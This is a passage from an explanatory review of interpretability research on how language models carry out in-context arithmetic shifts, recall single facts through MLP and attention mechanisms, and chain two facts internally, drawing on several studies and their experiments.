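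The contributions were largest at the answer tokens, such as the 8 in "5→8". When a prompt's examples contradicted one another, as "5→8" and "1→10" do, each answer token still contributed the offset of its own example, which would be 3 for the 8 and 9 for the 10. So the model must have subtracted one number from the other within each example before these heads gathered the results. The paper doesn't trace how earlier layers do this subtraction.

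When all five examples agree, a weak signal of the correct offset from one example tends to come with stronger signals from others. Hu and colleagues found this by measuring the signal at each answer token over 100 prompts and checking how the strengths varied together. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the later examples must be compensating for the earlier ones. The researchers call this self-correction.

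To get a sense of its size, scale the five signals so that each has a variance of 1. The variance of their total is then

5 + 2 × (sum of the correlations between the ten pairs)

For one of the heads in layer 15, the correlations add up to about −1.9 on average, so the variance of the combined signal is about 1.2, much lower than the 5 that independent signals would give. This evidence is correlational, and a more direct test would weaken the signal at one example and measure whether later examples make up for it. The effect was also less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B, where only the head with the periodic pattern showed it clearly.

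In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model builds a function vector from a single prompt on simple tasks. They found that the vector is approximately the sum of small signals from each example, with more weight on examples that make the task clear than on ambiguous ones. For instance, "2→4" could mean adding 2 or doubling, while "7→9" points much more clearly to adding 2. This weighting changes α(t) in the formula above, the attention to each example. The self-correction that Hu and colleagues measured changes z(t), the signal available at the example, so a model could do both.

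### When 1+1=3

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models examples of false arithmetic, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that follows the examples answers 7, and one that does ordinary addition answers 6. All six models tested gave the off-by-one answer at least some of the time, and more often with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 gave it almost every time with eight examples. In this comparison, the off-by-one answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not copy it.

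They then traced the extra 1 in Gemma 2 9B, using single-digit numbers and path patching between prompts with true and false sums. The heads they found resemble the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, which let a model repeat earlier text. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one head would record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head would use that record to attend to "Sally" and raise its score as the next token.

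According to Ye and colleagues, Gemma uses a similar arrangement to pass on a function instead of a word:

- **Previous-token heads** work at the answers in the examples. At the "=" in "1+1=3", the model has already prepared the answer 2. At the 3 that follows, these heads attend back to the "=" and register the difference between the two.
- **Function induction heads** work at the final "=". They attend to the answers in the examples, collect the registered difference and write "+1".
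- **Consolidation heads**, in the last two layers, attend mainly to the current token and seem to help settle the final answer.

To test this account, the researchers gave the model 16 false sums as examples, after which it gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. They then replaced the output of the six function induction heads with what those heads produce after true sums, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. General damage would have produced a mixture of wrong answers, so the model evidently still had the 6 for "3+3=", and the six heads were needed to turn it into a 7.

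The account of the other heads is less certain. Replacing the output of the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely, which supports their place in the circuit. But the consolidation heads together favour the ordinary answer over the off-by-one answer, and Ye and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

The identified heads are also not quite enough for the off-by-one answer to score higher. The researchers measured the logit of the ordinary answer minus that of the off-by-one answer. This difference was 7.17 after true examples and −1.26 after false ones. With only the circuit working, it was 0.56 after false examples, which corresponds to a faithfulness of 78.4%, so the ordinary answer still scored higher on average. Adding six more heads raised faithfulness to 89%, which corresponds to a difference of about −0.3, slightly in favour of the off-by-one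 answer.

### Pieces of +1

Ye and colleagues tested what each function induction head writes. They used prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model should repeat the 3, and added the output of one head at the final "=". For every digit x in the prompt, they recorded how the score of each possible answer changed. They also tested three heads that had shown weaker effects during the search.

Each of the nine heads performed only part of the computation. One in layer 39 promoted x+1, and one in layer 32 promoted every digit greater than x. One in layer 24 suppressed x, and one in layer 28 suppressed x−1. When the researchers summed the outputs of all nine heads, the total promoted x+1.

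Suppose that, after "3=", the model scores the digit 3 four points higher than any other digit. One head raises the score of 4 by two points, another raises every digit above 3 by one point, and a third lowers 3 by two points. The digit 4 has now gained three points and 3 has lost two, so 4 is ahead by one point, though no single head's change would have been enough to close the gap.

In 2023, Gould and colleagues described successor heads, attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next, such as Monday into Tuesday or 3 into 4. A successor head's step is built into its weights, whereas the output of function induction heads depends on the examples. After true sums, the same function induction heads mostly promote x and suppress x−1. With other offsets, the head in layer 39 changes its effect to match, and one in layer 25 contributes most when the offset is 2 or −2. The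 heads that suppress x can do so for all these offsets, because x, the ordinary sum, is wrong in each case.

Ye and colleagues also found the three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B, although the consolidation heads in Mistral were weak. Llama-2's function induction heads together produce something closer to +2 than +1, and the model gives the off-by-one answer only 6% of the time on single digits. The researchers suggest these heads may not have fully formed in this older model. Llama-2 is weak evidence for the mechanism anyway, because it gives so few correct answers to explain.

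### The same heads on other tasks

If the six heads in Gemma carry a general "shift the answer" function, they should matter outside off-by-one sums. Ye and colleagues tried four variations. The first two were sums that were off by other amounts and multiple-choice questions whose answers had all moved on by one letter, such as C where B was correct. The other two were a Caesar cipher, in which each letter stood for the one a fixed number of places further on, and addition in base 8.

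In all four, replacing the output of the six heads sharply reduced the number of shifted answers, and the model often went back to the unshifted ones. On the tasks with letters, the model still gave 12% of the shifted multiple-choice answers and 36% of the answers to a cipher with a shift of two. These figures fell to almost zero when the researchers also replaced the output of the three weaker heads, so those heads may be more important for letters than for numbers.

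Base 8 shows the limits of the mechanism. It uses only the digits 0 to 7 and carries at 8 instead of 10. For two-digit sums like those in the test, the base-8 answer is the ordinary answer plus 2 if the last digits add up to 8 or more, and the same as the ordinary answer otherwise. The researchers gave the model 32 examples and tested it on 100 prompts of each kind:

| Last digits add up to | Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Right adjustment |
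|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14% |

The model usually left the answer unchanged and occasionally adjusted it when it shouldn't have. It seems to have inferred that it should sometimes add 2, but not when to do so. It never adjusted an answer when the six heads' output was replaced, so even this partial success depended on those heads.

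These experiments are good evidence that Gemma reuses the heads, since letters and digits have little in common apart from their order. But every task involves moving a fixed distance along an ordered series, and Ye and colleagues say they don't claim that the mechanism applies to all functions. The tests also require a task the model can do, and Gemma managed only a few cipher shifts, such as 1, 2, 3 and 13.

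### Why the two studies found different heads

Both studies examined a version of Llama-3 8B, but they identified different attention heads. Hu and colleagues found heads in layers 13 and 15, while Ye and colleagues found function induction heads in layers 23 and 26.

The order of the steps probably explains most of this. In "5→8, 1→4, 2→", the offset is one of the two numbers the model adds, so it must be available at the last token before the addition happens. In "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the model can add 3 and 3 as usual, then add the extra 1 to the result. Layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues located addition in Llama 3.1 8B, lies between the two sets of heads.

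The studies' methods may have increased the difference between their findings. Hu and colleagues inserted their vectors a third of the way through the network, which favours signals that middle layers can use. Ye and colleagues began with heads that affect the output directly, most of which are in late layers. In Llama-2, they compared their heads with the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues had identified, and again found no overlap. They suggest that function induction heads serve the same kind of purpose as function vector heads, but only in tasks where late layers perform the second step. Neither paper reports removing the heads found in one study and testing the model on the other study's task, which would show how separate the two mechanisms are.

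Neither study explains how the model does the addition. The heads supply the offset, and some later component has to apply it. Ye and colleagues found that MLP layers matter at certain positions and suggest that these layers may carry out the +1, but they didn't examine the layers.

### One direction or several parts

In both studies, the offset is a sum of parts. For Hu and colleagues, the parts are a last digit and a rough size, and each of the three heads they found carries most of the offset by itself. For Ye and colleagues, the parts are the contributions of separate heads, each responsible for a different part of the change to the answer. These heads act close to the output, which may explain why their effects are easiest to describe by which answers they make more or less likely.

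Several dimensions also seem necessary when the prompt states the offset. Feucht and colleagues looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, just before the MLP in layer 18, that holds the offset. Their best results used 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, 14 for hours and 15 for plain sums. Replacing the offset in these dimensions changed the answer as intended in more than 95% of tests on months, weekdays and hours, but in only 64% of tests on sums. These counts are only loosely comparable to the six dimensions in the other study, because each of the three heads in that study has its own six.

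A small model can represent the number to add along one dimension. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes two-layer models trained only to infer and add offsets (1, 4, 7 and so on), with a separate token for each number. Attention in the second layer gathered the offset, and the MLP after it computed the answer. The vectors for the offsets lay in order along a straight line, which accounted for more than 99.9% of their variation. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets made the model add an amount in between. For example, a mix a third of the way from 1 to 10 corresponds to adding 4.

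Ye and colleagues may have seen a less useful form of the same averaging. They trained a three-layer model on a mixture of ordinary and off-by-two sums. It answered only 16% of the ordinary sums and 11% of the off-by-two sums correctly, but 76% of off-by-one sums, which were not in its training data. It apparently failed to infer which task the examples showed and used an offset halfway between the two.

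The small models may place offsets on a line more because of their training than because of the task. Like GPT-2 XL when trained only on addition, they may lack the periodic number representations that Llama learned from ordinary text. Averaging Llama's vectors for adding 3 and adding 13 would test whether it differs from the small models. If Llama places offsets on a line, it should add 8. If it relies on the circles for the offset's last digit, that digit should still be 3, and its answers should be split between adding 3 and adding 13.

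## How does a model retrieve a single fact?

A model can answer a sum it has never seen because sums follow rules, but it can't work out Michael Jordan's sport from his name. Other people called Michael or Jordan play different sports or none. The model must have memorised the connection between Michael Jordan and basketball in training, so its weights must contain it in some form. Researchers describe such a fact as a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball).

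### MLP layers as key-value memories

In 2021, Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy proposed that MLP layers work as key-value memories, and other researchers soon applied the idea to facts. It rests on the ordinary formula for an MLP layer, written as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream, kᵢ is the direction neuron i reads, vᵢ is the vector it writes, and σ is the nonlinear function. On this view, kᵢ is a key and vᵢ is the value stored under it. When x matches the key, the neuron activates and adds the value to the residual stream.

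Suppose attention has copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that x contains a 1 for each name. A neuron that computes max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1) has an activity of 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. If the neuron's value combines the directions for basketball, Chicago and the United States, the neuron retrieves all three at once when given the full name.

An MLP layer adds up the values of all its active neurons in proportion to their activity, unlike a database, which returns the one entry that exactly matches a key. A fact may therefore be spread across many neurons. The formula also doesn't explain how the model selects the one attribute needed to answer the prompt from all the information it stores about Jordan.

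### Enrichment, relation, extraction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard answer, which divides recall into three stages. Early MLP layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

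They tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. For example, the correct completion of "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple".

The researchers tested when information reaches the last position by blocking its attention to certain tokens in a few neighbouring layers at a time, a method they call attention knockout. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the sentence.

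They then examined the residual stream at the subject's last token, using the model's output layer to convert the vector there into scores for possible next tokens. In GPT-J, the top words for the quarterback Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". To measure this enrichment, they counted how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. When they set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero, it fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

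This measures association more than knowledge. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer adds to the last position. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer ranked the final answer first on 68.2% of the prompts, while an MLP layer did so on 31.3%. The right answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

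Geva and colleagues tested whether extraction depends on enrichment by giving the later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before the MLP layers had enriched them. This cut the rate of extraction by up to 50%. Patching in early vectors for the other tokens did less harm, so the drop seems to be at least partly due to missing attributes, and not only to the unfamiliar form of early vectors.

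Some facts may be stored outside the MLP layers. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the attribute.

### Looking for the lookup, neuron by neuron

The three-stage account treats enrichment as a single step. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain how the neurons carry out that step. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, all of whom they chose because the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

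The researchers first removed as much of the model as they could. For athletes with two-token names, attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the position of the surname, where the result is roughly the sum of one vector for each name. Five MLP layers, from layer 2 to layer 6 (counting from 0), then look up the sport. Much of the information about the sport reaches the output through one attention head in layer 16. The researchers replaced everything from this head onwards with a simple classifier built from the head's weights, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and read the sport straight after layer 6, accuracy was still 85%.

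The words before an athlete's name hardly matter. The team could read the athlete's sport fairly accurately even when they gave the model only the name, so the model apparently retrieves the sport before it processes any question about it.

This left five MLP layers to explain. The parallelogram constraint from addition also applies here. If a neuron in the first of these layers is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, another basketball player, it must also be active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, so the model needs an intermediate step.

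The simplest possibility is that many neurons each detect a particular combination of names, like the Michael Jordan neuron in the example above, and directly write everything the model knows about that person. The Google DeepMind team called this single-step detokenization and tested three predictions:

- **The five layers should work independently.** They don't. Cutting the connections between them made the model clearly worse, especially the connections from layer 2.
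- **The same neurons should supply all the facts about a person.** The team ablated each neuron in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The only pair of facts with a moderate correlation was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.
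- **The neurons that promote the sport should themselves combine the names.** Mostly they don't, because earlier layers have already done part of the work.

For the last test, the team needed to measure how far a neuron responds to the combination and not to each name separately. They calculated

excess = E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

where E is the neuron's average activity. If the names contribute separately, the excess is 0. If the neuron has an activity of 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise, the excess is 1. In the neurons that promote the sport, the neuron's own nonlinear function accounted for a median of only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already present in the neuron's input.

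They also considered a two-step process, which they called hash and lookup. Early layers would turn each full name into an almost random vector, unlike that of any other name, and later layers would connect these vectors to sports. This would solve the problem of Michael Duncan, since his vector would have little in common with Michael Jordan's. The MLP layers did go 60–70% of the way towards destroying the additive structure of the names. But two findings rule out pure hashing. Probes could read the sport increasingly well throughout the five layers, whereas a random vector would carry no information about sport. Early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. A mixture of hashing and gradual enrichment would fit the evidence, but the team found it very hard to devise a test that could refute it.

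One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was generally more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplified information that was already there. It was not specific to baseball, since it was also active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that there may not be much more to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help a model learn that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no general rule to learn and no reason to expect training to produce tidy intermediate steps. They recommended treating the early layers as one large table that converts a full name into a vector of attributes, and studying how later layers use that vector. They did not claim to have proved that the lookup is uninterpretable.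 1,500 athletes may be too few to work out what all of the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers do.

They also worked before transcoders were in wide use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, so studying neurons may not have been a mistake. But a short list of the important neurons wouldn't by itself explain why they respond to one name and not another.

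### Several sources of evidence for one answer

Extraction also turned out to be more complicated than in Geva and colleagues' account, where the last position uses the relation to pick out the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that much of this selection works by addition. They examined 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

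They multiplied each head's output by the model's output weights to see how much the head directly raises or lowers each token's logit, and they separated what the head takes from the subject from what it takes from the relation. They identified four sources of evidence at the last position:

- **Subject heads** take attributes from the subject. Some do this whatever the prompt asks, so a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks for his country.
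- **Relation heads** read the relation and promote many possible answers to it, such as a range of sports. Their output hardly depends on the subject.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both, and favour the right answer over other answers of the same type.
- **MLP layers** promote many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

A head counted as a subject head if, on average, its support for the right answer came at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. It counted as a relation head if the reverse was true, and as mixed otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

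The following invented example shows how such contributions could add up for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The numbers are changes in logits, and "Chicago" stands for Jordan's non-sport attributes.

| Source (invented numbers) | basketball | football | tennis | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
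| MLP layers | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

With only the subject heads, "basketball" and "Chicago" would tie. The relation heads don't favor one sport over another, and the MLP layers slightly favor "football". The mixed heads rank "basketball" first, but give it a probability of only 51% among these four words. Together, the four sources give it 94%.

The wrong answers in real models show traces of both kinds of evidence, the relation and the subject. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", Pythia 2.8B ranked "football" first, "golf" third and "quarterback" fifth. "Golf" is a sport, as the relation requires, and "quarterback" is Brady's position.

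This may also explain why attention layers ranked the right answer first on only 68.2% of Geva and colleagues' prompts. If several components each add a little, the sum can be right even when no single layer ranks the right answer first. But Chughtai and colleagues didn't measure how much each source matters overall, and their method captures only direct effects on the output. They also saw early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

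### The Michael Jordan graph

These studies examined heads, whole layers and neurons. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace the features involved when their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The attribution graph has two main paths.

One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport". These words activate features for sport in general, which activate "say a sport" features that raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The second path starts at "Jordan" and leads to features for discussions of basketball, which raise the logit of basketball and lower that of football. Features on both paths also affect the answer through attention alone, with no further MLP features in between.

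This closely resembles the additive account. The "say a sport" path acts much like the relation heads and the MLP layers at the last position, while the path from "Jordan" supplies the evidence about the subject. The negative effect on football adds to that account, because it means information about Jordan can also count against a wrong sport.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two paths were separate by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but affected the other group much less. If one path had run through the other, suppressing the earlier features would have weakened the later ones too. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second path also had a large effect on the answer.

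Because the attention patterns were held fixed, the interventions would miss any influence the word "sport" has on which heads attend to "Jordan". One would expect such influence if the relation acts as a query, and Chughtai and colleagues found that some subject heads do depend on the relation in this way. The two paths could therefore be less independent than they appear.

The transcoder didn't solve the problem that *Fact Finding* left unsolved. The group labelled "Michael Jordan" contains features for the name Michael, a feature in layer 1 that responds to the full name, and features for other celebrities. Some of its features also respond to unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The early full-name feature is informative, but Ameisen and colleagues still describe the process at "Jordan" as a complex set of mechanisms.

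### More than one route to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied enrichment again in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They examined which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer, rather than what each neuron does. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

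One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The researchers took the vectors at Merkel's name after a given layer and copied them into all later layers, so that those layers could not develop them further. They then looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Across the facts tested, the average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, though for some facts it was 15 or even 20.

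They then tested which of the earlier layers were necessary. They ran the model on a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Starting from Merkel's token embeddings, they tried to skip as many layers as possible, filling the skipped ones with activity from the Gates prompt. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. Repeating this gave a path, a short series of layers that together were enough to produce the answer.

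To look for other routes, they ran the search again and allowed paths to end at any layer. The main results were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the embeddings | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
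| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For most facts, then, no single layer performs the lookup. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, whose main paths skipped only 0.7 layers on average. Redundancy is the stronger finding because it is common in both models. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one still produced the right answer.

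The role of the alternative paths in normal use is less clear. Hochman and colleagues found them only by disrupting the model, and they say the paths may be remnants of training that an undisturbed model doesn't use. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of the Gates activity, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The lengths of the main paths hardly changed, so those results are more reliable.

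Another experiment tested whether the vector at the end of the main path contains everything the model needs. The researchers supplied this vector to all later layers and gave every earlier layer the Gates activity. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. The Gates activity may have caused some of these failures by adding evidence for "English". Putting the vector into every layer removed that evidence, but Llama still failed on 37% and Qwen on 62.7%. This second test also has a weakness, because early layers don't normally receive such a vector. Even so, the results suggest that later tokens often need information from the subject's intermediate states as well as its final one.

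### What remains of the three stages

Enrichment is the best-supported part of the account. Studies of five models, using different methods, all found that the subject's last token gains the relevant attributes in the early to middle layers. Newer results mainly revise the explanation of how this happens. Enrichment takes several layers, and other layers can often substitute for them. It also may not involve a complete internal record of who the subject is. Hochman and colleagues tried to make the models reproduce the subject's full name from the vectors along each main path, and this worked for only 12.9% of names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen.

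The account of the relation's role needs more revision. The relation does reach the last position and affect the answer, but it also promotes a set of possible answers by itself, and some attention heads supply the subject's attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them. The final choice depends at least partly on which answers both the subject and the relation support. It is still unclear how much the relation also guides attention, and measuring how the attention to "Jordan" changes with the question would help to settle this.

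Attention still carries the attribute to the last position, but the stages are less separate than the original account suggests. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation comes after the subject, so the tokens "plays" and "sport" can already collect information about Jordan. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of this in their mixed heads. Hochman and colleagues found that in half of Llama's main paths, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later tokens while the path was still under way. About 15% of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the model should not have found the attribute by then.

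### Is recall a basic operation?

The idea of stored facts may apply to more than facts about people and places. The philosopher Pierre Beckmann (2026) argues this in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, in response to the common view that neural networks work by combining simple features into more complex ones. Beckmann accepts that a network can detect a circle by combining its edges. But when a language model writes a biography of Michael Jordan from a short prompt, the prompt does not contain the biography's contents, so there is nothing there to combine.

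Beckmann calls the other operation feature recall. In his simplified example, the first half of an MLP layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the man. In the second half, this feature triggers whatever the weights associate with it, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. A feature for "bachelor" could trigger "unmarried" in the same way, so these associations need not be facts about the world. A model can also learn false associations.

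He recognises a serious difficulty, which is that both descriptions fit the same calculation. If input feature i has activity xᵢ, and w(i, k) is its weight on output feature k, then

yₖ = Σ xᵢ w(i, k)

One can read this as combining all the inputs to produce output k, or as each input retrieving its own stored row of weights and the layer adding these rows together. The two readings are mathematically equivalent.

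Beckmann accepts that the distinction may only be a useful way of looking at networks, but he also proposes a measure that could make it empirical:

ratio(k) = max |w(i, k)| / Σ |w(i, k)|

The ratio is near 1 when one input has almost all the weight, which suggests recall, and near 0 when many inputs share the weight, which suggests combination.

This measure seems to misclassify his own example. A feature for "plays basketball" should receive weight from the feature for every basketball player the model knows. With 100 players and equal weights, the ratio is 0.01, which would count as combination, even though only one player's feature may be active on a given prompt. Multiplying each weight by the input's activity on that prompt would avoid the problem. If only Jordan's feature is active, its share is 1. Attribution graphs already use this product as the strength of a connection, so researchers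 could calculate the revised ratio from existing graphs.

The distinction also applies to arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 combines two digits and then retrieves "ends in 5", much as Beckmann's example combines two names and retrieves a sport. But there are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, they all follow one rule, and each entry is useful in many sums. A model needs separate entries for a vast number of names, and no rule connects them. This probably explains why researchers have made more progress in describing how models look up a digit than in describing how they look up a sport.

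## How does a model combine two facts before it answers?

The capital of the state containing Dallas depends on two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each fact a hop, and they call Texas the bridge entity because it links the two. A model that reasons in writing can write "Texas" and then look up its capital. A model that has to answer at once must work out the bridge entity internally or answer without it, for example by recalling a similar sentence memorised in training.

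### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which make the names of capitals more likely in general. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

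The last step resembles the additive recall in the Michael Jordan prompt. The "say a capital" features should support Austin, Sacramento and Boston, while the Texas features should support Austin and Houston, so only Austin has support from both. Unlike in the Jordan prompt, the model first has to derive Texas from Dallas.

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time by reversing its activity, as in the addition experiments. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

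They also replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas", the shortcut from Dallas to Austin wasn't strong enough to override the new state.

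This result shows that the second step is more than a stored link between Texas and Austin, because the model can apply it to a state that the prompt never mentions. However, when the inserted features represented somewhere other than a US state, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate them more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for this prompt. Alternatively, the word "state" may itself favour the capitals of US states, and the inserted features have to overcome that effect. Repeating the swaps in a prompt about countries would help to separate the two explanations.

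### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Templeton and colleagues examined a longer chain in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, before attribution graphs were available. Their prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model completes with "Sacramento". They ablated features one at a time and measured how much the score of "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany", the model's most likely alternative.

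The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, the word "capital", Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. These are the steps one would expect, but they were hard to find by looking for the most active features. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten whose ablation most affected the answer.

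Because the dictionary covered only one layer, the experiment couldn't show whether the Lakers feature activated the California feature or Bryant's name activated each one separately. The Dallas graph and the swaps do provide evidence about the order of the steps, but for a different prompt and model.

### How often models chain facts

Both examples are successes that researchers chose to present. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such chaining is, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types and Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

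To test the first hop, from song to singer, the researchers converted the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into token scores, as Geva and colleagues had done for single facts. They then checked whether the start of Stevie Wonder's name scored higher than it did in the same prompt with "Thriller", a song by someone else. It did about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the smallest model, the rate peaked at 71% in the last layer, so no later layer could use the name. When the comparison prompt kept "Superstition" but replaced "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of", the rate peaked at 63%, at layer 20.

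For the second hop, they altered the model's activity to strengthen its internal recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions should become more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 60% of cases, where chance would again give 50%.

Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, which Yang and colleagues compare with a chance rate of 25%. But if success on one test were unrelated to success on the other, the expected rate would be about the same (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42), so the average is weak evidence that the two hops work together. The variation between question types is more informative. For up to 23% of the types, both tests succeeded on more than 80% of prompts, so some types seem to elicit chaining reliably. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

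These tests measure only whether a score rises, and they check for the bridge entity in one place. Yang and colleagues expect the process to be spread over more layers and tokens, so their figures may be too low.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts, because the model may have seen the first and last items together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions where this could have happened. A stricter precaution is to invent facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up statements such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python". When asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language, the models often answered correctly without writing out any steps.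 They couldn't have memorised the answer, because the fact about Kevin was invented.

The models also succeeded when the two facts appeared together in training or in the prompt. This is strong evidence that models can chain facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but it doesn't show how often they do so with facts from ordinary text.

Models can also infer which two hops to take. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports a test in which Gemma 2 27B saw pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern" and then had to complete "Oshawa,". The expected answer is "Ottawa", the capital of the country where Oshawa is, but the prompt never mentions countries or capitals. The model seemed to represent the country first, and a very small set of attention heads identified it. The model relied more on this route when the prompt contained more examples, much as more examples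 helped models infer an offset in addition.

### Why the second hop fails

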